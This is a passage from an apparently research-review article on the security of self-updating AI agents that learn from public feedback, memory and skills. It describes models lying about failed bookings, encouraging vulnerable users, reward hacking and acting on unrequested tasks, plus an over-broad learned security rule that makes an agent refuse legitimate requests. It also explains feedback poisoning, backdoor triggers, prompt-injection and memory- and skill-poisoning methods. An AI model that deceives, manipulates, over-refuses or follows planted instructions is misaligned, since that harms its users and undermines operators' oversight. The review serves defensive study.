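The easiest defence is to mark which text came from strangers, as yoyo does with its random markers. In 2024, Hines and colleagues tested several forms of marking, which they called spotlighting. The attack success rate fell from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on the model's normal work. However, those attacks were not designed to beat the marking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injections and related attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

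Developers can also train a model to put the operator's instructions before the user's and to give text from a web page no authority. Meta trained SecAlign-70B to ignore instructions in such text, but Dziemian and colleagues found that the openly available models in the contest, including SecAlign-70B, were generally less robust than Claude and GPT. They found only a weak link, which was not statistically significant, between a model's general ability and its resistance to attacks. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

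A third approach puts a filter between the web and the model. Anthropic's filters, called probes, inspect the text that a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the newer Shade attacker, probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. But at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38, so filtering of this quality slows a persistent attacker a lot but doesn't stop one.

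Results improved when Anthropic added a second filter that checks the agent's actions. In the browsing test, the two filters together reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded from 10 out of 110 to none. This test is easier than Shade because its attacks were written against an older model and not adapted to the filters. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

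Filters have an extra drawback in a public feedback channel. Instructions for an agent don't belong on a web page about hotel prices, so a filter can treat any it finds there as suspicious. But almost every feature request is an instruction, so a strict filter blocks honest users, while one that lets polite requests through also lets through an attack like GitLost.

### Keeping the reader away from the tools

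Because models can always make mistakes, some researchers try to limit what a deceived model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works in three steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees the web pages or emails.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a date or an address. It has no tools.
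3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action, it checks rules such as "don't send a private file to an address that came from an email".

A planted instruction can still make the second model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's choice of actions.

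CaMeL needs a trusted request to start from, though, and a self-updating agent steered by public feedback has none beyond its general goal. The agent reads posts to find out what to do next, so its planning model has to see them for the feedback to have any effect, and that again lets strangers write the request.

A compromise is to let the reading model pass on only a form with fixed fields. For a bug report, the form might contain the affected command, the type of failure and a test that reproduces it. The planning model would then choose among known types of work and never see the stranger's sentences. That should stop most hidden commands, but new ideas rarely fit a form, and they are one of the main reasons to ask the public.

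A harmful request can also fit the form. For example, somebody might ask the agent to stop asking for confirmation before it deletes files, because the question is annoying. Nothing in the post is hidden, many users may agree, and a version that passes every test is easy to write. A defence that separates commands from information would correctly classify the post as a suggestion and pass it on. Deciding whether to accept it takes judgement, which the tests described here barely measure. In the contest, every harmful action was related to the agent's task but clearly against the user's wishes. Dziemian and colleagues left less clear-cut cases for later work.

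Restricting the agent's permissions helps more against leaks than against bad updates. Removing any part of Willison's trifecta would have prevented GitLost. But an attacker who wants to weaken yoyo doesn't need private data or a way to send information out, because the harmful commit is the goal. The agent can't do its job without reading strangers' posts and changing its own code.

A person could approve each run before the agent reads an outsider's post. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval would prevent every attack they studied, but the outsider would get no automated response. Approving the run makes an attack possible again, since a maintainer can easily miss what is wrong with a post. Checking the finished change instead would catch some attacks, including visible ones like the deletion request. But an agent that waits for a person to approve each update no longer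 meets Lin and colleagues' condition of autonomous control.

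## Experiments on AI systems that learn from approval

Approval affects an agent more slowly than an instruction hidden in a post, which works only if the agent obeys it while reading. The system collects ratings, and a later round of training or rewriting makes it produce more of whatever people rated highly. This goes wrong if raters lie, and it can also go wrong if they are honest but easy to please. Researchers have tested both problems, mostly on chatbots and writing assistants rather than on agents that change their own code.

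### One user with a vote

Some chatbot developers train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, a form of preference tuning. *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT-led paper by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues first posted in July 2025, describes how an attacker can abuse this training even though users can only rate the model's answers, not write them. The attacker supplies a true answer and a false one and asks the model to pick between them at random. The attacker gives a thumbs-up if the model picks the false answer and a thumbs-down if it picks the true one. The developer's records then contain a false answer that the model itself produced and a user liked.

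The random choice matters because training has little effect on an answer that the model was already almost certain to give. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. In a simple model with two possible answers, a thumbs-up then shifts the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The false answer comes up in a fraction p of attempts, so the average shift per attempt is proportional to

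p(1 − p)

The model learns most from each attempt when p, the probability that it gives the attacker's false answer, is one half. If the attacker simply ordered the model to repeat the false answer, p might be 0.99, and the model would learn about 1/25 as much from each attempt. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of trials, so stronger models also follow the request to choose at random, although Hillel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5.

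The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on another model of that size. Both are small by current standards. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer to a normal question, with no request to choose at random.

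| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 5% | 51–65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The 65% comes from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. Hillel and colleagues also measured an upper bound by writing the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. This raised the figures to 97% for multiple-choice questions and 93% for open questions.

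An ordinary user's false facts changed which option the model chose far more than what it wrote unprompted. Even when half of a set of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, only 16% of open answers contained the planted claims. By contrast, 60% of the model's coding solutions contained the insecure code, which turns off the check of a website's identity when a program connects to it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between two things it has already learned is easier than teaching it something new. The code result is more worrying for a coding agent, since a model trained on a lot of public code has already learned many bad habits.

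Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary users had rated answers on other subjects, so their ratings didn't contradict the attacker's. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so an operator who watched only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

The effect seems to depend on the training method. Most of these results come from KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, the paper reports only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

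### Corrections to suggested code

Some code assistants also learn from users' edits to suggested code. This gives an attacker more control than a vote does, because the attacker writes part of the training data. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack on a small code model with 350 million parameters. They used public Python code to simulate five successive batches of user feedback and planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One backdoor made the model suggest an outdated encryption protocol when a user asked for a secure connection in a code comment.

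Nine poisoned samples out of 85,082 in the last batch were enough to make the model produce the attacker's code in 21% to 69% of the cases where the trigger was present, depending on the backdoor. Sun and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts to do this on a service where 100,000 users share their feedback.

When the attacker poisoned only the first batch, at the same low dose, all three backdoors had disappeared after two more batches of clean feedback. At a dose of 1%, however, two of the three still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean batches. Repeating the injection brought faded backdoors back, so an attacker who keeps posting can undo this recovery.

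Filters performed poorly. The one that caught the most malicious insertions removed at most 55% of them, and it would have discarded 46% of the feedback if everyone had been honest.

Sun and colleagues also attacked an assistant that leaves its model unchanged and stores users' corrections as examples for later prompts, which is closer to an agent with a memory. The assistant accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections, but few affected other users, with success rates between 0.6% and 8.8% depending on the attack and the search method. Attacks that relied on the model copying a pattern almost never worked with one poisoned example, but succeeded at least 95% of the time when all four examples in a prompt contained the pattern. An agent that stores similar remarks from many accounts could face the same problem, even if each remark is harmless by itself.

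### Prompts rewritten from scores

yoyo can't change its model's weights, so the training experiments apply to it only loosely. Prompt optimisation is a better match. One language model answers requests, something scores the answers, and another model (or a second copy of the same one) reads the scores and rewrites the first model's standing instructions.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues attacked this process in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, presented at EACL in March 2026. They began with a one-line prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant and let GPT-4.1 rewrite it over 50 rounds, with ten scored requests per round. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 300 harmful test requests that the model answered instead of refusing. The rate started at 0.07 or 0.08 with GPT-4.1 and at 0.01 with GPT-5.1.

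| What the optimiser received | Largest rise in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, genuine helpfulness scores | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests, genuine correctness scores | 0.18 |
| Fake praise inside the requests | 0.23 |
| Fake praise, with only 10% of requests from the harmful set | 0.10 |
| Fake praise, with each request clearly marked | 0.07 |
| Tampered scores | 0.48 |
| Tampered scores, GPT-5.1 | 0.24 |

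Harmful requests alone did no damage when the scores measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser added instructions to refuse such requests. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a score for correctness, the same requests made the model less safe, even without any tampering. The helpfulness score probably penalised harmful answers, while the correctness score did not. A count of thumbs-up on a forum also has no separate term for safety, so it reflects safety only if voters consider it.

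In the fake-praise attack, the attacker adds an invented high score to the text of a request likely to produce a harmful answer, and the optimiser processes it as a real score. Putting markers around each request cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07. yoyo's markers around issues serve a similar purpose, so they probably help against fake scores as well as hidden commands. Praise might also teach an agent to obey what it reads, which would make every later post more dangerous.

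But markers can't help against tampered scores, which arrive through the proper channel, just as fake votes on an issue do.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the worst of the 50 rounds, so an operator who stopped at another round might have ended up with a safer prompt. In the tampered runs, the score also directly rewarded harmful answers, a more extreme signal than most forum campaigns would send. Still, the GPT-5.1 result suggests that a stronger model reduces the problem without removing it.

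### Honest users who can be charmed

Even if every account belongs to a real person who votes sincerely, a system that learns from their approval can learn to please them in ways that harm them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In one setting, the model booked travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and also to talk users out of the trip.

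In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues set up the experiment so that only 2% of these users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Any consistent difference between the two groups was enough, even if no description called a user gullible, because training rewards a model for giving each group the answer it likes.

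This makes the problem easy to miss. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, someone who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no increase in either after training.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before training. In the booking setting, the model then stopped lying about the result but more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

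Williams and colleagues used language models as the users and built the weakness into them, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. It shows that a model can find the weakness if it exists. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour, so the result isn't limited to Llama.

Evidence from real users is less dramatic. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but Meta has published more detailed measurements. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions and tested them on the public, with at least a million prompts per version. The version with the strongest training got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score, given by a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%.

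The share of the chatbot's responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said "bye" at every turn. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model had learned to reproduce this sign of satisfaction. A milder version gained 9.7% more hearts with a 4% loss in helpfulness, which Han and colleagues considered a reasonable trade-off.

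Hearts carry some information, since new users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active the following week. But users rarely give hearts to justified refusals, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped. An agent that has to turn down bad feature requests faces a similar problem, because it gets little approval even when it declines well.

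*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of real chatbot conversations and found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. People often praised a model for going along with something it should have refused. GPT-4o-mini correctly classified users' messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither only 55% of the time. More recent models probably do better, but an agent that scans a forum for approval will still misread some of it.

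Complaints contain more usable information because they often explain what was wrong. But when Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to improve a model, it did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Playing to an audience

A forum resembles an audience more than a private chat, because many people see the same text and the most popular version wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of competition with two models of about 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real source material, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. They then trained the models on the versions most of the audience preferred. In some runs, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

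The models became more persuasive and, in most cases, less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the news article to 80. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

The paper reports a 189% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, as the share of posts containing it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama was the exception, and its share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

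El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches Llama wrote before and after training, and participants chose the post-training version in 520 of 925 cases. This is good evidence that the simulated audience had something in common with a real one. It doesn't show that people were rewarding lies, because the checks found no misrepresentation in about 97% of the post-training pitches. Most of the advantage must have come from better writing.

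An agent can learn to cater to an audience without any training. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with an agent that reads its earlier social media posts and rewrites them to attract more engagement. The posts also became more toxic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such an agent's actions change what it reads next, which gives it repeated chances to exploit a small flaw in its goal. yoyo's memory summary creates a similar loop, because the agent's notes on how people reacted shape its next replies.

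### Finding the lesson in the text

When training changes a model's weights, nobody can simply read what it learned. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026), Biddulph and Carroll examined whether prompts are easier to check, following up work by Williams and colleagues that Carroll co-led. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The system earned a reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI and for giving sceptical users a sensible answer.

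Biddulph and Carroll trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on these rewards. For another copy, they left the weights unchanged and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus rewrite its instructions. Both approaches produced models that told trusting users what they wanted to hear. The rewritten instructions usually stated this strategy openly, and deleting those lines greatly reduced the behaviour. The trained model's written reasoning rarely explained why it treated the two kinds of user differently.

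The set-up made the strategy easier to find than it would be in practice. In most runs, the optimiser was told to look for exploits, partly because the models otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them. The model that deleted the bad lines also had information about which exploit to look for. In a few cases, the instructions led to the behaviour without stating it.

Even so, the result favours agents that keep what they learn as text. If yoyo's memory contained a line advising it to agree with enthusiastic users, anyone who opened the file could see it. An operator should probably check new lines soon after the agent writes them, because yoyo's daily job reduces older entries to themes, and such a line could become a harmless-sounding theme like "people value encouragement".

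### A small crowd and a code change

Most of these systems received approval for something they had just written. People vote on yoyo's issues before the agent has built anything, and the votes go to proposals that other people wrote. The agent can't earn those votes by doing its work in a pleasing way, though it has more influence over them if it opens its own issues or recommends features in discussions. Thanks, complaints and replies come after the work and reach the agent through its memory, so it is more likely to learn to charm people from them than from the vote count.

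Ratings are also much scarcer. Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand, so a million prompts produced roughly 1,000 hearts before the change and 1,280 after it. A project that gets 20 thumbs-up a month would get about 26 after the same improvement, and chance alone often moves a count of 20 by four or five. An agent could hardly learn to charm people by trial and error from so few ratings. But a language model doesn't need many examples to write down a general lesson. Zhao and colleagues' optimiser changed its instructions after ten requests. An agent with few ratings is more likely to make the mistake of drawing a firm rule from one warm reply.

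Honest votes dilute fake ones. When Hillel and colleagues trained a model, honest feedback didn't dilute the attack in the same way because it concerned other subjects. An agent's memory probably behaves more like the trained model than like a vote count. Even if many people use a forum, a false remark about an obscure setting may be the only thing anyone has told the agent about that setting.

A public setting makes it harder to tell different people different things. Williams and colleagues' model could encourage one user in private, but anyone can read a reply on GitHub and object to it. An agent could still favour the regulars who praise it most, and yoyo already has the information it would need to do so, because its notes on people include their usernames.

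Anyone can test a code change, unlike a reassuring answer about drugs, but a bad change can still pass tests and win approval. The insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* skips the identity check, so it connects whenever secure code would, and sometimes when it shouldn't. It passes an ordinary connection test, and users who were tired of certificate errors are grateful for it. Only a test that checks whether the program rejects a bad certificate would catch the problem.

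A coding agent that hides an error message instead of fixing the fault is doing the equivalent of the false booking. Users stop complaining and post thanks in the thread, but the fault remains. An operator can make this harder by requiring a test that reproduces the reported fault before the agent starts work, and keeping the test where the agent can't access it. The agent then has to fix the fault to pass, regardless of what users post.

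## Experiments in which web content becomes memory, skills or code

A single web page can change what an agent does if the agent saves part of it as memory or a skill, whereas it usually takes many ratings for approval to have that effect.

### Read, store, reload, act

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ZOMBIE AGENTS*, describe such an attack in four steps. Their example is a company's support agent that keeps notes on what solved each problem:

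1. While working on one employee's problem, the agent reads a troubleshooting page that contains planted instructions.
2. It stores a note on what worked, and the note includes part of those instructions.
3. Days later, the software reloads the note for a different employee's problem.
4. The agent acts on the instructions, for example by sending parts of the second employee's request to an outside address.

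Yang and colleagues tested web agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. The first, a sliding window, keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest, so planted instructions normally disappear after a while. The attack kept the instructions in memory by making the agent revisit the hostile page, which added a fresh copy each time. The second, a retrieval memory, keeps entries in a database and loads those most similar to the current task. Here the attack surrounded the instructions with sentences on many subjects so that they would match many tasks.

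The agents first did tasks that led them to the hostile page, then did 20 unrelated tasks. The planted text was still in the sliding window at the end, whereas ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled up. Over 300 bait tasks, about 240 copies of the attack accumulated in the retrieval database, which held 3,000 entries. When an agent loaded 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

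The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent stored its experience. Agents that kept the raw history carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks, compared with about 12% for those that stored short reflections and 3% to 15% for those that stored refined lessons. Rewriting often removed the instructions as noise. The lower rates are probably the better guide for yoyo, because its one-sentence insights are closer to refined lessons. However, yoyo loads its memory summary into every prompt, so an instruction that survives rewriting doesn't need to match the task to reach the agent.

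Standard warnings and markers lowered the success rate by only about 10–15% and left it above 60%. The markers surrounded the web page but not the memory, so the planted text was no longer marked once the agent had stored it. yoyo's markers similarly surround incoming issues.

All these rates apply only when the agent has read the hostile page, which the bait tasks ensured. It is reasonable to assume that an agent that reads strangers' posts on a schedule would do so too, although few attackers could count on 300 exposures.

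### Malicious code that the agent copies

A coding agent can also pick up malicious code by imitating it, without obeying any instruction. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep a library of skills, which are small programs. For each task, the agent retrieves the five most similar skills, reads their code, then writes and stores a new skill. The researchers added eight malicious skills to 232 harmless ones and gave the agents 153 real software problems. The agents could read the planted skills but not run them, so any harm had to come from code they wrote themselves.

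The malicious code sent out access keys (fake ones, in a sealed test environment). Wu and colleagues surrounded it with comments and code that made it look like required infrastructure, and all six models copied it.

| Model | Tasks in which the agent copied the pattern | After removal of the planted skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | Fell back at once |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | Held steady |
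| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | Rose to 68% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | Rose to 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | Declined slowly |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | Fell back at once |

A planted skill appeared among the five skills retrieved in 78.4% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the pattern in 53.3% of those, or 41.8% of all tasks. Nearly every copy then ran and contacted a stand-in for the attacker's server. Without the misleading surroundings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the malicious code in 11.1% of tasks.

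The last column of the table comes from a longer test, in which newly written skills replaced half of the library in each of five rounds. Wu and colleagues withdrew the planted skills after the first round. Whether the infection then survives depends on how many new copies each infected skill produces per round:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill after retrieving it, q is the average number of times that tasks retrieve the skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that survive the replacement. The infection dies out if ρ is below 1 and can keep going if ρ is above 1. With c = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, for example, tasks have to retrieve each infected skill more than 3.3 times a round on average for the infection to keep going.

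Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general-purpose skills that kept matching new tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied more often, but its skills were so specific that the agent stopped retrieving them for later tasks. When Wu and colleagues put measured values into the formula, it wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would continue, so the formula is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting it.

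Their highest rate, 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks), comes from planted skills whose descriptions matched one type of task. A control version without the malicious code or its surroundings scored 46.7% on the same measure, so the attack itself accounts for less than half of the 86.7%.

The agents in this experiment used a skill library rather than forum posts, and they had to write a reusable tool for every task, which gave them many chances to copy. But an agent that finds a code example in a bug report also reads it just before writing code. yoyo's instruction to write its own implementation may not do much to prevent copying, since these agents wrote their own implementations too.

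### Skills that look cleaner than their source

Turning an agent's experience into a skill can make harmful actions harder to detect. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 fake records of an agent's past work, in which a harmful action such as sending data to an outsider appeared under a harmless description such as "backup". They gave the records to SkillX and Anything2Skill, two systems that turn experience into skills. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout, including to judge whether the records and skills were malicious. It flagged 98.5% of the original records but only 11.4% of the skills SkillX made from them. For Anything2Skill's document mode, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%.

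Labels seem to explain part of this. In a sample of SkillX's skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content and 10.0% when it also saw their names and descriptions. A reviewer should therefore probably read the code before its description.

Deleting the original records did not remove the skills. In a test with 25 tasks, the system selected a harmful skill for ten tasks before the deletion and for eight afterwards, which the paper reports as a survival rate of 80%. A selection counted only if the pattern detector or the judge flagged the skill as harmful, and these detectors missed most of the poisoned skills, so the true number of harmful selections could be higher. Ying and colleagues ran nothing against a real service, so the number of harmful actions could be lower than the number of selections.

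An attacker may not even have to plant a record. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes an attack in which someone only submits task requests, and the agent's own work on them turns a harmless skill into one with a hidden trigger. Anyone who can open an issue can submit a request. But when Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on spreadsheet tasks as a comparison in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, the resulting skills produced the attacker's output in none of 120 tests.

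### What "persisted" means in Hermes

Lin and colleagues compared two popular open-source assistants. Hermes reviews its recent conversations and writes new skills as program files without asking for approval. OpenClaw learns through add-ons, and the version tested queues new skills until the user approves them. The researchers ran both assistants on GPT-5 and gave each one 40 pieces of hostile content, three times per piece. Ten were designed to corrupt the agent's behaviour, ten to leak system secrets, ten to exhaust its resources and ten to build profiles of its users.

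All 40 persisted in Hermes, meaning that Hermes wrote them to disk as skill files. Later sessions may not have run every file, and some files may have done no damage. Some of the content was hardly an attack. In one case, a user mentioned stress at work in confidence, and Hermes wrote a skill that looks for signs of emotional distress.

By default, Hermes's security scanner skips skills that the agent writes itself. Lin and colleagues tested the scanner separately by sending the same content through the route for installing outside skills, where it stopped one of the 40. The paper's abstract attributes this result to the self-update route, where the scanner did not run.

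OpenClaw held all 40 skills for the user's approval. No one acted as the user and reviewed them, so the result shows that the queue works but not that people would reject the skills in it. Some of the skills would be easy to approve by mistake. For example, one that Hermes wrote looked like a routine tool for checking login tokens but sent them to an outside address.

### How thanks can teach the wrong lesson

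In the attacks described so far, the agent encountered something hostile while it was learning. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary thanks can make an agent easier to attack later, even if no attacker interferes with its learning.

They gave OpenClaw add-ons that learn from the user's reactions and tested it on five kinds of task involving files, email and the chat program Slack. In the learning phase, a simulated user asks the agent to read a document, report what it says and complete the task it describes. The document might end with a request to create a file. The user thanks the agent if it does everything and otherwise points out what is missing.

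In the test phase, the user asks only for a report or summary of a new document. An outsider has added a similar task to the document, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. Wang and colleagues checked the result, for instance by looking for the new file, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did.

The agents learned in one of two ways. For some, another model, GPT-5.2, wrote skills after each of 12 conversations, and the software added these skills to later prompts. For others, 64 steps of reinforcement learning changed the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the five tasks.

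| Model | Skills, before | Skills, after | Weights, before | Weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Results varied widely between tasks. After learning skills, GPT-OSS-120B created an unrequested file in an online drive in 87.5% of tests, up from 10%. When it read a chat post, it added an unrequested person to a Slack channel in only 5% of tests, up from zero.

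An operator who checked only whether the agent did its job could mistake the change for progress. In the email task, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the summary the user wanted in 44.2% of conversations before learning and 97.5% after. After learning, it also added a colleague to a channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations.

Praise causes this because it doesn't show why the action was right. In every learning conversation, the document contained a task and the user had asked the agent to do it. Two different rules would therefore have earned the same thanks:

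- If the document contains a task, do it.
- If the document contains a task and the user has asked for it, do it.

The rules lead to different actions only when a document contains a task that the user hasn't asked for, and the agent never encountered that case while learning. Of the 17 skills that GPT-OSS-120B used in the online drive task, seven prescribed carrying out such tasks, eight more gave examples of doing so, and none required the user's permission.

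Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the praise for Qwen3.8-27B on one task, creating a file.

| What the agent learned from | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% |
| 12 conversations with praise for doing the document's task | 35.8% |
| The same 12 requests, with criticism for doing it | 0.0% |
| The 12 praised conversations, plus 12 with praise for reading a document that contained no task | 35.0% |
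| The 12 praised conversations, plus 12 with praise for leaving an unrequested task alone | 5.8% |

Adding harmless conversations made almost no difference, because both rules lead to the same behavior when a document contains no task. Praise for restraint worked because it added cases in which a document did contain a task, which is where the rules differ.

The rate for this model and task varied widely between experiments. In the main experiment, it stayed at 0% after the agent had learned skills, because those skills happened to include asking the user first. In a later test, it reached 97.5%. The rate seems to depend a lot on which lesson the agent happens to write down. In the later test, markers around the document and a reminder about permission cut the rate to 47.5%, still far above the 0% of an agent that had learned nothing.

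The learned behavior also extended to actions that had never received thanks. With seven of the learned skills in its prompt, Qwen3.8-27B carried out harmful instructions, such as deleting files or inventing calendar events, in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with one of 162 without skills. Wang and colleagues had selected these instructions in an initial screening, so the rate isn't typical of all harmful instructions.

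Researchers already knew that self-updating agents can develop unsafe behaviour without an attacker, just by accumulating experience. Lin and colleagues credit Shao and colleagues (2025) with the first experimental evidence of this. Wang and colleagues add a specific cause and a way to reduce the effect.

### Thanks on a forum

Applying Wang and colleagues' result to an agent steered by a forum is an inference, because they didn't test one. Like Meta's chatbot, an agent such as yoyo probably gets little approval for justified refusals, so most of its thanks are for doing what a post asked. The rule "build what people ask for" then fits its experience just as well as "build what people ask for if it serves the project and stays within the operator's limits". If the agent writes the shorter rule into its memory, a hostile request is more likely to succeed the following week.

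More thanks for ordinary requests wouldn't correct this, just as the 12 harmless conversations didn't. The confusion may be even more likely on a forum, because yoyo's permission comes from standing instructions that a thank-you comment is unlikely to mention, whereas the user in Wang and colleagues' study gave permission in the same message as the task. An operator could supply the missing examples by recording approval whenever the agent rightly refuses a request, and by planting a few requests in the queue that the agent should refuse.

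### Security rules that block honest users

An agent can also learn to refuse too much. In *POISONING SELF-EVOLVING SECURITY POLICIES IN LLM AGENTS*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that writes security rules after an attack. They planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel, and the agent obeyed. SED correctly identified the harm and wrote a rule against it, but the rule was often so broad that the agent then refused legitimate requests to add people.

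With a Nemotron model as the agent, one such attack reduced the legitimate membership requests completed from 50 of 50 to 18 of 50 (36%). The agent wrongly refused at least one request in each of the ten runs. It did unrelated tasks as well as before, and all 60 later injection attempts failed, so SED would have scored perfectly on a security test. In another batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Further normal use brought the success rate back to only about 60–65%.

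The attack has to succeed once before SED can learn from it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 didn't follow the planted instruction, so SED had nothing to learn from. SED can also go wrong without an attacker, because its judge sometimes mistook legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, for harmful ones. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

Like the skills in Wang and colleagues' experiment, SED's broad rules left out who had asked for the action. On a forum, this omission might let someone block a whole category of improvements. For example, a person who wanted yoyo to stop changing its network code could post obvious attacks involving that code and hope that the agent learns to refuse every request about it.

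### Safeguards on the update itself

A filter on incoming posts can't catch a bad lesson that an agent draws from harmless posts. Some safeguards therefore check what the agent is about to save, and others limit or undo the effects of what it has saved.

| Safeguard | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Testing a new security rule on legitimate requests before saving it | Legitimate tasks completed rose from 52% to 88% (Noor and Jiang) |
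| Having a model review new skills before saving them | Blocked 9.2% of poisoned skills in SkillX and 26.7% in Anything2Skill (Ying and colleagues) |
| Telling the agent not to copy code that presents itself as mandatory | Copying fell from 20.3–41.8% of tasks to at most 1.8% in the main test (Wu and colleagues) |
| Holding new skills for a person's approval | Held 40 of 40, with no test of what people would approve (Lin and colleagues) |
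| Deleting the harmful rule | Planted answers fell from 200 of 200 to none (Koh and colleagues) |
| Quarantining skills that the agent wrote | A proof, but no measured rate |
| Recording where each change came from | Not measured in these studies |
| Staged release | Not measured in these studies |

**Checks before saving.** In Noor and Jiang's check, a model invents eight legitimate requests similar to the action that the new rule forbids. If the rule is too broad, SED rewrites it, at most twice. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, the check raised success only from 44% to 60%, while success was 72% when SED was shown one legitimate example as it wrote the rule. Both methods supply a contrasting case, much like praise for restraint.

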